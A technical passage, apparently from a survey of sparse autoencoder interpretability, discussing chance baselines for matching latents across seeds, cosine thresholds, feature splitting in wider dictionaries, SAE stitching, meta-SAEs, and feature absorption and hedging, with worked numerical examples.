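Two real dictionaries, unlike two sets of random directions, concentrate in the same parts of the space, because SAEs learn to reconstruct activations, which vary much more along some directions than others. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of decoder vectors, a count of the dimensions they occupy, and found it was about 80% of the full dimension for stable latents and 59% to 65% for unstable ones. Random directions spread evenly over 60% of 768 dimensions would have a best match of about 0.2.

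A component that many latents share would matter more. If every decoder vector had a cosine of 0.5 with one common direction, any two of them would have an average cosine of 0.25, and the best chance match would be around 0.37. Neither effect brings the best chance match close to 0.7. To reach that level, 16,384 random directions would have to lie in about two dozen dimensions, which is possible for a tight cluster of latents but not for a whole dictionary with the effective ranks above.

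This problem therefore affects mean cosines more than the share of latents matched above a high cutoff, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports each score against a random-dictionary baseline computed for that score.

### Controls for false matches

The theoretical baseline assumes random directions, so *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also tests a baseline made from trained ones by randomly rotating the entire partner dictionary. The rotation preserves every angle within that dictionary, including those in any dense clusters, but destroys its correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair of latents across the two dictionaries reaches 0.7, so dense packing alone does not produce matches.

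The rotation moves the partner's clusters to a different part of the space, though, so it cannot rule out matches that arise because both dictionaries have many latents in the same region. A latent there might pass the cutoff with a neighbouring direction that represents something else. To check for this, the study correlates the activations of each stable latent with those of its best match in another seed over 1.31 million tokens. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

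The median correlation between a latent and its best match is 0.90 for TopK SAEs with 64 or 128 active latents. The median is at most 0.03 for the second-best match, for the latent's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, and for a random latent that activates equally often. At 64 active latents, agreement is 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of latents and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth, the opposite of what we would expect if crowding produced false matches.

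This is good evidence that pairs above 0.7 usually respond to the same thing, but it covers only latents that already count as stable, not those below the cutoff.

Gerasimov and colleagues checked for chance matches by training SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. At a wide range of cutoffs, few of the latents were stable and most were unstable. SAE training therefore does not produce recurring latents from just any activations. Written descriptions of the untrained model's latents still scored well, so a recurrence test can detect a failure that an interpretability score misses.

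### Moving the threshold

A cosine of 0.7 has no special mathematical significance. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Projecting one vector onto another at that angle keeps about half of its squared length, which is far more than expected by chance in 768 dimensions, but the two directions still differ substantially.

The best argument for a cutoff near this value is that Paulo and Belrose found two clusters of matched cosines, one of close matches and one of poor ones. Moving the cutoff within the gap between them reclassifies few latents. The pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agree have an average cosine of 0.72, against 0.33 for the rest. But 0.72 is so close to the cutoff that many of the agreed pairs probably fall below it, so the exact share of latents counted as matched does depend on the cutoff.

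Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cutoff for several kinds of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2. A stricter cutoff necessarily lowers the stable fraction and raises the unstable fraction for every kind, but the ranking of the methods stays the same. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty have the largest stable fraction, followed by JumpReLU SAEs, with TopK and BatchTopK nearly tied for the smallest. The ranking therefore depends less on the cutoff than the percentages do.

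A cutoff can also be set from the data. For each sparsity level, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* takes the best cosine between a latent and several random others, and uses the 95th percentile of those values as the cutoff. At 256 active latents, this raises the matched share from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%, though part of the increase may be noise, because about 5% of chance matches pass such a cutoff by construction. The share is still far below the 65.7–83.5% at 64 and 128 active latents, so an unsuitable cutoff does not fully explain the low agreement at 256.

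Song and colleagues found that matched latents with higher cosines had more similar descriptions. They matched latents between two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, then used language models to describe each latent and to rate the similarity of the two descriptions in a pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.07 and 0.11 averaged 1.7, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those above 0.58 averaged 8.3. The experiment cannot show whether 0.7 is a better cutoff than 0.6 or 0.9, because all three fall in the top range, which contains 13,640 of the roughly 16,400 pairs, and each average rests on only 20 sampled pairs.

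Reporting results at several cutoffs avoids having to choose a single one. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs for networks that solve physics equations, gives the mean and median cosine similarity and the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

### Matching by activations and effects

Decoder cosine compares latents only by their direction. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each latent as the cloud of activation vectors that activate it, with more weight on those that activate it strongly. They project the clouds into a common space and measure the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the least amount of movement needed to turn one into the other. They developed the method to compare latents from different layers, where activations occupy different regions and decoder cosine is harder to interpret.

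Li compares what latents do to the model. The test subtracts one latent's contribution from every token at a layer, runs the remaining layers, and records the change $\delta$ in the output. It then repeats this with the latent's one-to-one match from another seed, which gives a change $\delta'$. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta\rVert^2}$$

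with both sums taken over a set of held-out images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the original change.

Li ran the test on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which convert images into vectors. In three settings with 2,560 matched pairs each, 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs passed. None passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions had stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents.

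All the passing pairs in these settings had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs above 0.7 failed. In the setting with the lowest overall pass rate (304 of 512), 59% of the pairs above 0.7 passed, compared with 79% and 89% in the other two. Latents that count as shared by their cosines can therefore differ considerably in their effect on the model.

The reason is visible at the layer itself. Suppose a latent activates with strengths $z$ along direction $d$, and its match with strengths $z'$ along $d'$. On one token, the squared distance between their contributions is $z^2 + z'^2 - 2zz'c$, where $c$ is the decoder cosine. Summing over tokens and dividing by the sum of $z^2$ gives what Li calls the layer error:

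$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $r$ is the overall size of the match's activations relative to the original's, and $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations. With a decoder cosine of $c = 0.7$, even a match that activates on the same tokens in the same proportions has a layer error of at least 0.51, about twice the 0.25 limit. If $\rho$ is 0.90, the decoder cosine has to be at least 0.96 to stay within the limit. A cutoff of 0.7 is reasonable for judging whether two latents respond to the same concept, but much too loose for treating them as interchangeable in an experiment.

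Li also used the layer error to predict the result of the output test, which avoids running the later layers for every latent. On the first set of images, this prediction was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the two cosines. One of its errors persisted on new images, for a pair with a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. The later layers had amplified a difference that had looked small.

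A failed match might also mean that the other SAE has split the latent into several. Li tested this by building replacements from several latents of the other dictionary. With the most flexible replacement, a weighted combination of all of them, 1,852 pairs passed, compared with 1,790 for single matches in the same setting. Among the pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or less, it turned at most 11 failures into passes in any setting. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures, at least when the combination is tested on images that Li did not use to fit it.

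The percentages may not carry over to language models. Li's SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, and in the setting with the lowest pass rate they had 552 latents active per token, about ten times as many as a typical Gemma Scope dictionary. The pass rate also depends on the chosen limit. In that setting, it is 7.5% with a limit of 0.1, 12% with 0.25, and 16% with 0.5.

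## Feature splitting in wider dictionaries

A latent in a narrow dictionary often corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one, each only a partial match. Researchers call this feature splitting. A wider dictionary can also pick up patterns that the narrow one missed, and it can merge latents. Telling these cases apart is the main difficulty in deciding whether a given width is the right one.

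### The first reports

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023, after training SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same layer of their one-layer model. The narrowest SAE had one latent for base64 text, and it was active on every token of base64 strings. The next widest had three such latents, and the widest had many more.

Of the three latents, one preferred letters and another preferred digits. These two raised the probability of nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. The tokenizer usually merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit suggests that the next character is not a digit. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. Its top examples contained base64 that decodes to readable text,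 while those of the other two did not. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, so this split at least follows a real difference in the data.

The team then traced how latents for technical writing changed with width. For each pair of latents, they computed the cosine similarity of the activations once on the tokens where the first latent was active and once on those where the second was, and linked the pair if the larger value exceeded about 0.4. The narrowest dictionary had three latents for technical writing, while the wider ones had separate latents for different fields of mathematics and physics, and even for the articles "the" and "a". The more specific latents also had more specific effects on the model's predictions. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem", and a more specific one for machine learning raises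 the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The links did not form a tree, because latents at one width both split and merged to form those at the next.

Splitting also explained why many latents in the narrow dictionaries respond to every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These latents were odd because a one-layer model can learn which token tends to follow "P" without using neurons. The single "P" latent in a narrow dictionary apparently summarised many latents that Bricken and colleagues found in wider dictionaries, which respond to "P" in different contexts and have different effects on the output.

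Based on these cases, they conjectured that there is an ideal set of features which an SAE of unlimited width would return. They also conjectured that the model stores related features in tight clusters, and that an SAE with too few latents covers each cluster with one broad latent. If so, the exact width matters less than it might seem to, and a narrow dictionary is a useful summary of a wide one. Splitting should also stop once every latent matches one feature. They were not sure that splitting would stop, because some features might be continuous families of directions, which no finite list of latents describes uniquely.

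After moving from one layer to eight, Anthropic's researchers kept finding interpretable latents but no clear evidence that these were the "true features" or that they had found all of them. They reported this in the update that contains *Features in an 8-layer Model*, by Jermyn, Conerly and colleagues. Feature splitting made the lack of evidence less surprising to them, and they left open whether features are only "a pragmatically useful abstraction".

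### Why splitting lowers the loss

A small example shows what an SAE gains by splitting. Suppose base64 tokens come in two kinds, with these activation vectors:

$$x_{letter} = (1,\ 0.4), \qquad x_{digit} = (1,\ -0.4)$$

Both share a large component, and they differ in a small one. A narrow dictionary has room for one latent, which points along the shared direction (1, 0). It reconstructs every base64 token as (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. A wider dictionary can remove this error in two ways. It can keep the general latent and add one latent for each difference, (0, 1) and (0, −1), or it can replace the general latent with two specific ones that point straight at the two vectors. With a penalty of 0.05 for each active latent, the losses on a base64 token are:

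| Dictionary | Latents used | Active per token | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general latent | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| General latent plus two differences | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Two specific latents | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The split dictionary has the lowest loss and needs fewer latents than the one that keeps the general latent. An L1 penalty gives the same order, because the activations sum to 1.4 in the middle row and about 1.08 in the last. The two specific latents have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the general latent and 0.72 with each other, so they form the kind of cluster that Bricken and colleagues saw.

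The same arithmetic shows why a wide SAE may split a common latent before it covers a rare feature. If base64 makes up 1% of all tokens, using one extra latent for the split lowers the loss by 0.16 on each base64 token, or 0.0016 per token on average. Using that latent for a missing feature of length 1 that occurs on 0.1% of tokens lowers the loss by 0.95 on each of those tokens, or 0.00095 per token on average. The split lowers the average loss more unless the missing feature occurs on more than about 0.17% of tokens.

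The SAE is trained only on the activation vectors, and in this example they are the same whether the model has separate features for letters and digits or one base64 feature and a small adjustment. Training would favour the two specific latents in either case. Feature splitting in the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has separate features.

The extra latents sometimes carry no new information. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can cover these with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider one can use nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Both reconstruct every coloured shape equally well, but the sparsity penalty favours the wider one.

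### Detecting a split with sparse probes

We can look for splits inside a single dictionary, without comparing it to a narrower one, if we can label a concept independently. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) did this in *A is for Absorption*, using the first letter of a word as the concept. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for a word's first letter, recorded the activations at the word, and ran them through Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

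Their tool is the k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only *k* latents. To build one for the letter L, they train a classifier on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, keep the *k* latents with the largest weights, and train a new classifier on those alone. They repeat this with *k* from 1 to 15 and score each probe on words left out of training. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's "L" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of L-words it finds):

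$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A probe's F1 score should jump when it can use a second latent if the two latents share a concept, but change little if one latent covers it. For a dictionary at layer 0 with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 105, F1 rose clearly from one latent to two for the letter L but stayed nearly flat for N. One of the two latents for L was for lowercase "l" and the other was for capital "L".

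If one latent finds 85% of the L-words and another finds the remaining 15%, both without false alarms, the first alone has an F1 of 0.92 and the pair has an F1 of 1.00. Chanin and colleagues found that splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1 in the cases they inspected, so they count any rise above 0.03 as a split. By this measure, splitting is more common at higher sparsity.

The threshold of 0.03 is a judgement, and it misses small splits. If a second latent fires in place of an otherwise perfect one on 5% of the L-words, adding it to the probe raises F1 by only 0.026, so the split is not counted. Such small losses matter for absorption, in which a general latent stays silent on some of its own cases. The method can also overcount splits, since a second latent might improve the probe by correcting the first one's false positives rather than by covering part of the same concept. It is still necessary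 to look at the examples that activate each latent, as Chanin and colleagues did for L. The method also works only for concepts that someone has labelled, so it would not have found the base64 latent for readable text.

Chanin and colleagues do not consider a split like the one for L a problem. Both latents are easy to find, and whether one "L" latent or a pair is more useful depends on the task.

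### What the Gemma Scope ladder shows

Lieberum and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents from Gemma Scope's feature-splitting suite for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, wider dictionaries reconstruct the activations better, and replacing the activations with the reconstruction raises the language model's prediction error less. The researchers warn that this does not mean wider dictionaries cover a greater range of features, because part of the extra capacity may go into splitting. They are unsure whether splitting makes an SAE more or less useful.

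They also measured how often each latent is active over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, at the setting where L0 is about 50 for every width. Most latents are active less often in wider dictionaries, but a constant L0 lowers the average frequency whether or not latents split. With 50 latents active on each token, the average latent is active on about one token in 330 in the narrowest dictionary, which has 16,384 latents, and about one in 10,500 in the widest. Splitting common latents and adding latents for rare patterns would both produce this shift, so the frequencies are not evidence for one over the other.

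The exception is a cluster of latents that are active on a very large share of tokens. Unlike the general base64 latent, this cluster remains as the dictionary widens, so a 32-fold increase in capacity does not split every broad latent.

### Stitching a wider dictionary into a narrower one

Leask and colleagues designed SAE stitching to distinguish between the two explanations that fit the frequencies. A reconstruction is a sum over the active latents, so one can add a latent from a wide SAE, with its encoder and decoder weights, to a narrow SAE and see whether the reconstruction error falls.

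Adding a latent from a wider SAE to a narrow one should reduce the reconstruction error if the narrow SAE has nothing like it. If the narrow SAE already has an equivalent, the two latents will represent the same thing twice. For example, if the narrow SAE exactly reconstructs an activation vector of length 1 using a single latent, adding a duplicate of that latent doubles the reconstruction and raises the squared error from 0 to 1. The duplicate therefore has to replace the old latent instead of being added alongside it.

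Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort them by cosine similarity. With $c_{ij}$ for the cosine between latent $i$ of the wider dictionary and latent $j$ of the narrower one, latent $i$ is novel if

$$\max_j c_{ij} < \theta$$

and otherwise it is a reconstruction latent. They set $\theta$ to 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, after looking at which latents lowered the error when added. A latent whose best match has a cosine of 0.5 is thus novel in one model and a reconstruction latent in the other, and the shares for the two models are not comparable.

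The method adds novel latents directly. For the rest, it links every pair of latents across the two dictionaries whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold, then swaps each connected group as a whole. For example, if one narrow latent links to three wide ones, all three replace it together. The constant offsets of the two SAEs are nearly identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.997), and exchanging them has a negligible effect on the error.

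In the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 latents (43%) are novel, meaning they have no close match in the 768-latent dictionary. The other 57% are reconstruction latents. Adding all the novel latents to the narrower SAE lowers its squared error by almost 10%, roughly half of the 18% gap between the two SAEs.

The wider SAE has a latent for "make sure" with no good match among the narrow SAE's 768 latents. The narrow SAE's squared error is 2.70 on tokens where this latent is inactive and 3.29 where it is active. The wider SAE's errors are 2.23 and 2.52. Both SAEs have higher error where the latent is active, but the narrow SAE's error rises by twice as much. The pattern is similar when averaged over all 657 novel latents.

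Leask and colleagues moved in small steps from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups. Each addition raises L0, while swaps lower it on average because the wider dictionary represents the same information with fewer active latents. They report in the main text that swaps reduce the error on average, but write in an appendix caption that swaps generally increase it. The endpoints suggest that swaps reduce the error overall, at least for the first step, since adding the novel latents lowers it by almost 10% and the swaps must account for the rest of the 18% reduction. A swap made on its own could still increase the error, because the wide SAE's latents learned to work together.

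The same ladder shows how much each doubling of the width buys. Leask and colleagues trained all eight SAEs on 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty, and the percentages in the table follow from their errors:

| Width | L0 | Squared error | Fall from previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
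| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

The error keeps falling as the dictionary widens, though by smaller amounts, and some of the early gains come from a higher L0. If the dictionary were complete at some width, we would expect the error to level off there, but it has not done so by 98,304 latents.

Leask and colleagues conclude that narrow SAEs are incomplete. This is well supported in the sense that they miss useful directions that a wider SAE captures. Reconstruction error alone would not show that directions are missing, because it could come entirely from latents that are slightly off or too coarse, but stitching rules out that explanation.

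Novel latents are not necessarily features of the model, because a latent that captures some leftover variation will lower the error whether or not the model uses that direction. A latent can also lack a match for reasons unrelated to width. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents were reconstruction latents, so about 6% would count as novel with no change in width. The 43% figure is well above that baseline. But the baseline is probably higher in very wide dictionaries, since Paulo and Belrose found counterparts for only 30% of the latents in their dictionary of about 131,000, though under a stricter test. At such widths, many "novel" latents may be specific to one training run and have little to do with the added capacity.

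Stitching also revealed reconstruction latents with high cosine similarity to several latents of the narrower dictionary. These resemble the blue square example more than the base64 one, because they combine features that the narrower dictionary kept separate. The links that Bricken and colleagues drew between latents for technical text were similarly tangled.

### Decomposing latents with a meta-SAE

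If wide dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. To do this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an ordinary SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and was trained on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. Each direction activates four meta-latents on average. Because 49,152 examples are few for SAE training, they went through the set 2,000 times.

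The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into ones for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that begin with R. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

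To test such descriptions on a larger scale, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe the meta-latents and then choose which of five latents a set of descriptions belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This suggests that many latents of a wide dictionary are roughly sums of latents from a narrow one.

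The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. If the 49,152 directions and the 2,304 meta-latents were all random, the best match for a direction in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.14 and account for about 2% of the direction's squared length, so four meta-latents would explain about 8%. Training would raise this a little, but 55% clearly indicates structure.

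The meta-latents also leave 45% of the variance in decoder directions unexplained. If the average decoder direction is close to zero, explaining 55% of the variance corresponds to a cosine of about 0.74 between a latent's direction and its reconstruction, barely above the usual cutoff for calling two latents counterparts. The meta-latents for Einstein would describe any famous German physicist whose name starts with E about equally well, and whatever makes the latent specific to Einstein may lie in the unexplained part.

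Splitting alone could produce much of this result. In the base64 example, both specific latents have a cosine of 0.93 with the general direction. A meta-SAE trained on them could reconstruct 86% of each one's squared length with a single meta-latent pointing along that direction. So latents can score well without being built from several independent concepts, although the decompositions of Einstein and rugby do look like combinations of such concepts.

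### A direction can be decomposable and still matter

The meta-SAE results are evidence against the claim that each latent of a wide dictionary is atomic. Leask and colleagues infer that wider SAEs fail to find canonical units. That inference may be wrong even if the decompositions are correct, because the model might use a direction as a unit even though we can write it as a sum of others.

Bricken and colleagues had encountered this problem in 2023, when they found hundreds of latents for the word "the", each active in a different kind of text. They distinguished two ways a model could represent "the" in a physics paper. In a compositional code, one feature for "the" and another for physics are both active. In a local code, a single feature represents "the" in physics. Their SAE might have learned a local code only because the L1 penalty favours fewer active latents. But they thought the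 model probably does use a local code to some extent, because separate features can only add up their effects on the next token.

Suppose the feature for "the" raises the score of nouns by 2 and the feature for physics raises the score of physics words by 2. After "the" in a physics paper, the score of the noun "Lagrangian" rises by 4. If the best prediction would raise it by 6 there but only by 2 elsewhere in the paper, adjusting the two features cannot produce both increases without disturbing other predictions. A feature for the combination can add the missing 2.

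A combined feature of this kind would also look decomposable. Bricken and colleagues argue that features with similar effects on the output have similar directions, so a feature that favours nouns and physics words would lie near the directions for "the" and for physics. A meta-SAE would then break it into these two parts and a remainder, just as it would if the SAE had invented the combination. We therefore cannot tell from decoder geometry which explanation is right. The descriptions do not help much either. Shi and colleagues point out that a network need not use a feature just because people can describe it well.

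A better test is whether the model's output depends on the finer distinctions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues approached this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* by training end-to-end SAEs, which keep the sparsity penalty but aim to preserve the language model's output instead of its activations. If the splits mattered for the model's predictions, these SAEs should split features about as much as ordinary ones.

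"Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning" compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts. The ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token, the end-to-end SAE needed 28, and a variant that also had to preserve activations in later layers needed 37. The researchers measured splitting by the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. On average, this was 0.166 higher for the ordinary SAE than for the end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than for the variant. The ordinary SAE also had more working latents, but the researchers found that this did not explain the difference.

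This suggests that some of the splitting in ordinary SAEs helps reconstruct details that hardly affect the output. The evidence is indirect, since latents can be close together without having split from one parent. The variant is probably the fairer comparison, because an SAE that only has to match the output can do so by using the later layers in ways the model normally does not. The variant's latents are only slightly less clustered than those of ordinary SAEs.

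Leask and colleagues also tested whether wider dictionaries isolate known concepts better. They trained single-latent probes on eight datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews or identifying a text's language. The effect of width varied across datasets, whereas accuracy should improve with width if wider SAEs came steadily closer to the model's own units and the model had units for these concepts. A broad concept such as sentiment may well be easier to find in a dictionary that has not yet split it, so the result is better evidence about which width suits a task than about which latents the model uses.

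## Absorption in wide dictionaries and hedging in narrow ones

Some splits are harder to notice than the one between capital and lowercase "L", because the general latent remains and still seems to cover the whole concept. But it fails to activate on some examples of the concept, and a more specific latent activates on those instead. Chanin and colleagues named this "absorption". Dictionaries that are too narrow tend to have another fault, hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own.

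### Why the training objective rewards absorption

Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", so the first is present whenever the second is. Let their directions be perpendicular unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$, and let each feature have strength 1 when present. The activation vector is then $f_1 + f_2$ on "short" and $f_1$ on any other word starting with S.

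One solution gives each feature its own latent, and both are active on "short". Another keeps the general latent for ordinary S-words, turns it off on "short", and points the decoder direction of the "short" latent halfway between the two features:

$$d = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \sqrt{2}\, d = f_1 + f_2$$

Both solutions reconstruct "short" exactly, but they incur different penalties:

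| Solution on the word "short" | Activations | L0 | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Starts with S" absorbed into "short" | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The encoder can easily turn the general latent off on "short". If the latent's encoder row is $f_1 - f_2$, its value is 1 on an ordinary S-word and 0 on "short". The second solution therefore has the lower loss, although its "starts with S" latent fails to activate on "short". A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption still frees one of the *k* places for another latent.

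Chanin and colleagues also prove that partial absorption pays off. In their proof, the decoder direction of the "short" latent is $f_2 + \delta f_1$, and the general latent is active on "short" at strength $1 - \delta$. Every $\delta$ from 0 to 1 gives a perfect reconstruction, and the average L1 penalty is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. The proof lets decoder directions grow longer than one, so the L1 cost of "short" falls from 2 to 1 instead of 1.41. With directions of length one, the cost is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls all the way. Training with an L1 penalty can therefore move towards absorption in small steps. An L0 penalty rewards only the last step, because both latents remain active until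 $\delta$ reaches 1.

To test the mechanism, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features, one present 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The common feature's latent stopped responding when both were present, and the decoder direction of the rarer feature's latent became the sum of the two feature directions. The latents for the other two features, which were equally rare, did not change, so the effect came from the hierarchy rather than from rarity. A BatchTopK SAE trained on twelve features showed the same pattern.

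Absorption is less complete when the features are less tightly linked. A merged latent adds its two features in a fixed proportion, so it cannot match a general feature whose strength varies. When the experiment varied this strength, the general latent had a weak activation of 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and was inactive when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. When the rarer feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation was 0.67 on inputs with both.

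### The word "short" in Gemma 2

The example comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the full activation vectors and looked for the latent whose encoder row was closest to the probe's direction. Latent 6510 best matched S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It responds to most words that start with S but not to "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active on that word instead.

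The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Ablation experiments showed that the model's answer for "short" depends on the part of latent 1085 that points along "starts with S", not on the rest of the latent. Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero on the word's token and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activations so that it would not affect the result. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared.

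The cosine is 0.12, not 0.71 as in the worked example, because the two components are not equally strong. If the direction for "short" is eight times as strong as the one for "starts with S", the merged direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the latter. Absorption then lowers the L1 penalty from 9 to 8.06, which removes 94% of what the general latent would have added, compared with 59% when the two are equally strong. A general feature that is weak relative to the specific one is therefore especially prone to absorption.

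At the same proportions, the merged direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the pure direction for "short", so two dictionaries would pass any of the usual matching cutoffs on this latent even if only one of them absorbed the letter. The general latent's decoder direction does not change, and its encoder row only has to subtract an eighth of the "short" direction. If every absorbed word had the same proportions and the directions were perpendicular, it would take about 67 words to push the encoder cosine below 0.7. Matching by cosine can therefore show that two dictionaries both have a "starts with S" latent without showing that the two latents miss the same words.

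### How often it happens

The absorption rate counts such cases automatically. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues

1. find the main latents for the letter with k-sparse probes, so that an ordinary split such as capital and lowercase "L" does not count as a failure;
2. collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive;
3. estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those words, using at most 200 words per letter;
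4. count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds that of the runner-up by at least 1.0.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{words the linear probe classifies correctly}}$$

Suppose the probe finds 1,000 S-words, the main latents miss 150 of them, and a single other latent passes the tests on 60 of those. The absorption rate is then 6%, although the main latents miss 15% of the words.

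They chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and report that any threshold between 0.5 and 3.0 for the lead over the runner-up would work equally well. The measure is conservative because it ignores words on which two latents share the absorbed direction and words on which the main latent is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablations at the word have little effect.

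Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. In Gemma Scope, the rate is higher for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents than for those with about 16,000, and higher at low L0. The wider dictionaries also trained on twice as many tokens, which may account for some of the difference between widths, but the derivation above predicts the same trend because a wider dictionary has room for more specific latents that can absorb general ones. The rate varies greatly between letters and has no clear trend across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained with an L1 penalty on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

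Choosing a different L0 does not solve the problem. At low L0, the first-letter latents are rarely wrong when active but miss many words, while at high L0 they activate on more of the right words but also on wrong ones. The latents also did not reliably control the model's answer. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the one for another. This worked better with the narrower dictionaries, and well on average in some of them, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others.

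All these rates come from one kind of task, naming a word's first letter, which probably favours absorption. A latent for a specific word always implies that word's first letter, so it can absorb the letter feature. Many other concepts are linked more loosely, and the toy experiments suggest that absorption is weaker for them. We therefore cannot infer from the rates for letters what share of a dictionary's general latents have such gaps, or how reliable a latent would be for detecting deception, the kind of use that worries Chanin and colleagues.

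Absorption has been found in at least one case outside spelling. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of several widths on a small language model for children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

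### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse with width, but narrow dictionaries introduce a different error, called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own, a latent mixes in parts of other features that are positively or negatively correlated with its main one.

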